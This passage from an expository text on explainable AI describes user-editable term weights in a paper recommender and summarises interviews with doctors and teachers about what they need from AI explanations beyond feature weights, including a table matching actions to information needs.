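A complete list of terms, like the one in EluciDebug, reduces this conflict. Radensky, Downey and colleagues, in *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems*, added one to the same website, with buttons to raise or lower each term's weight. One participant noticed the name of an author the system kept suggesting in the list, and lowered its weight to see papers by less familiar people. Among the 30 participants, those with both the list and explanations of individual papers seemed to care less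 about variety in those explanations. They also felt better able to say how the system should improve. Neither result was significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

### What doctors and teachers need besides weights

All these systems serve one person's interests or tastes, but the doctors and teachers whom Mansi and colleagues interviewed make decisions about other people. Most of what these participants wanted to do could not be done with a weight alone. Of the 60 actions in the catalogue, 13 use the AI system directly, 17 take place outside it, and 30 are mental, such as comparing options. Participants mentioned mental actions 2,190 times, actions outside the system 270 times, and direct use of the system 200 times.

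None of the 12 kinds of information in the catalogue is specifically about feature weights. The closest are how a person's data connect to the output and how the model works in general. One of the actions is changing how the model works, including its weights. Matching weights to the other actions takes some judgement:

| Action | What a weight or contribution offers | What else the person needs |
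|---|---|---|
| Change how the model works | The number to change | Permission, and a way to test the change |
| Correct a patient's or student's data | A hint about which entries affect the output | The correct value |
| Compare the output with professional knowledge | The factors behind the output | Medical guidelines or teaching standards |
| Consider another drug | Little | Side effects, costs and the patient's history |
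| Interpret a colleague's rejection of the advice | Nothing | The colleague's reasons and experience |
| Get help with the system | Nothing | Whom to contact, and how soon they will reply |

Participants most often mentioned information from trusted outside sources, such as guidelines and research papers. One doctor said that a pain specialist's rejection would mean more than a junior doctor's. Another wanted to see each drug's cost next to the recommendation, to judge whether patients could afford it.

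With a shared model, a user who finds a bad weight usually has to ask someone else to change it, because the change would affect other people's patients or students. If that takes too long, the explanation may be useless. One doctor wanted answers to medical questions within about 20 minutes. A teacher who places students in courses said they would lose faith in the system if a correction took a semester.
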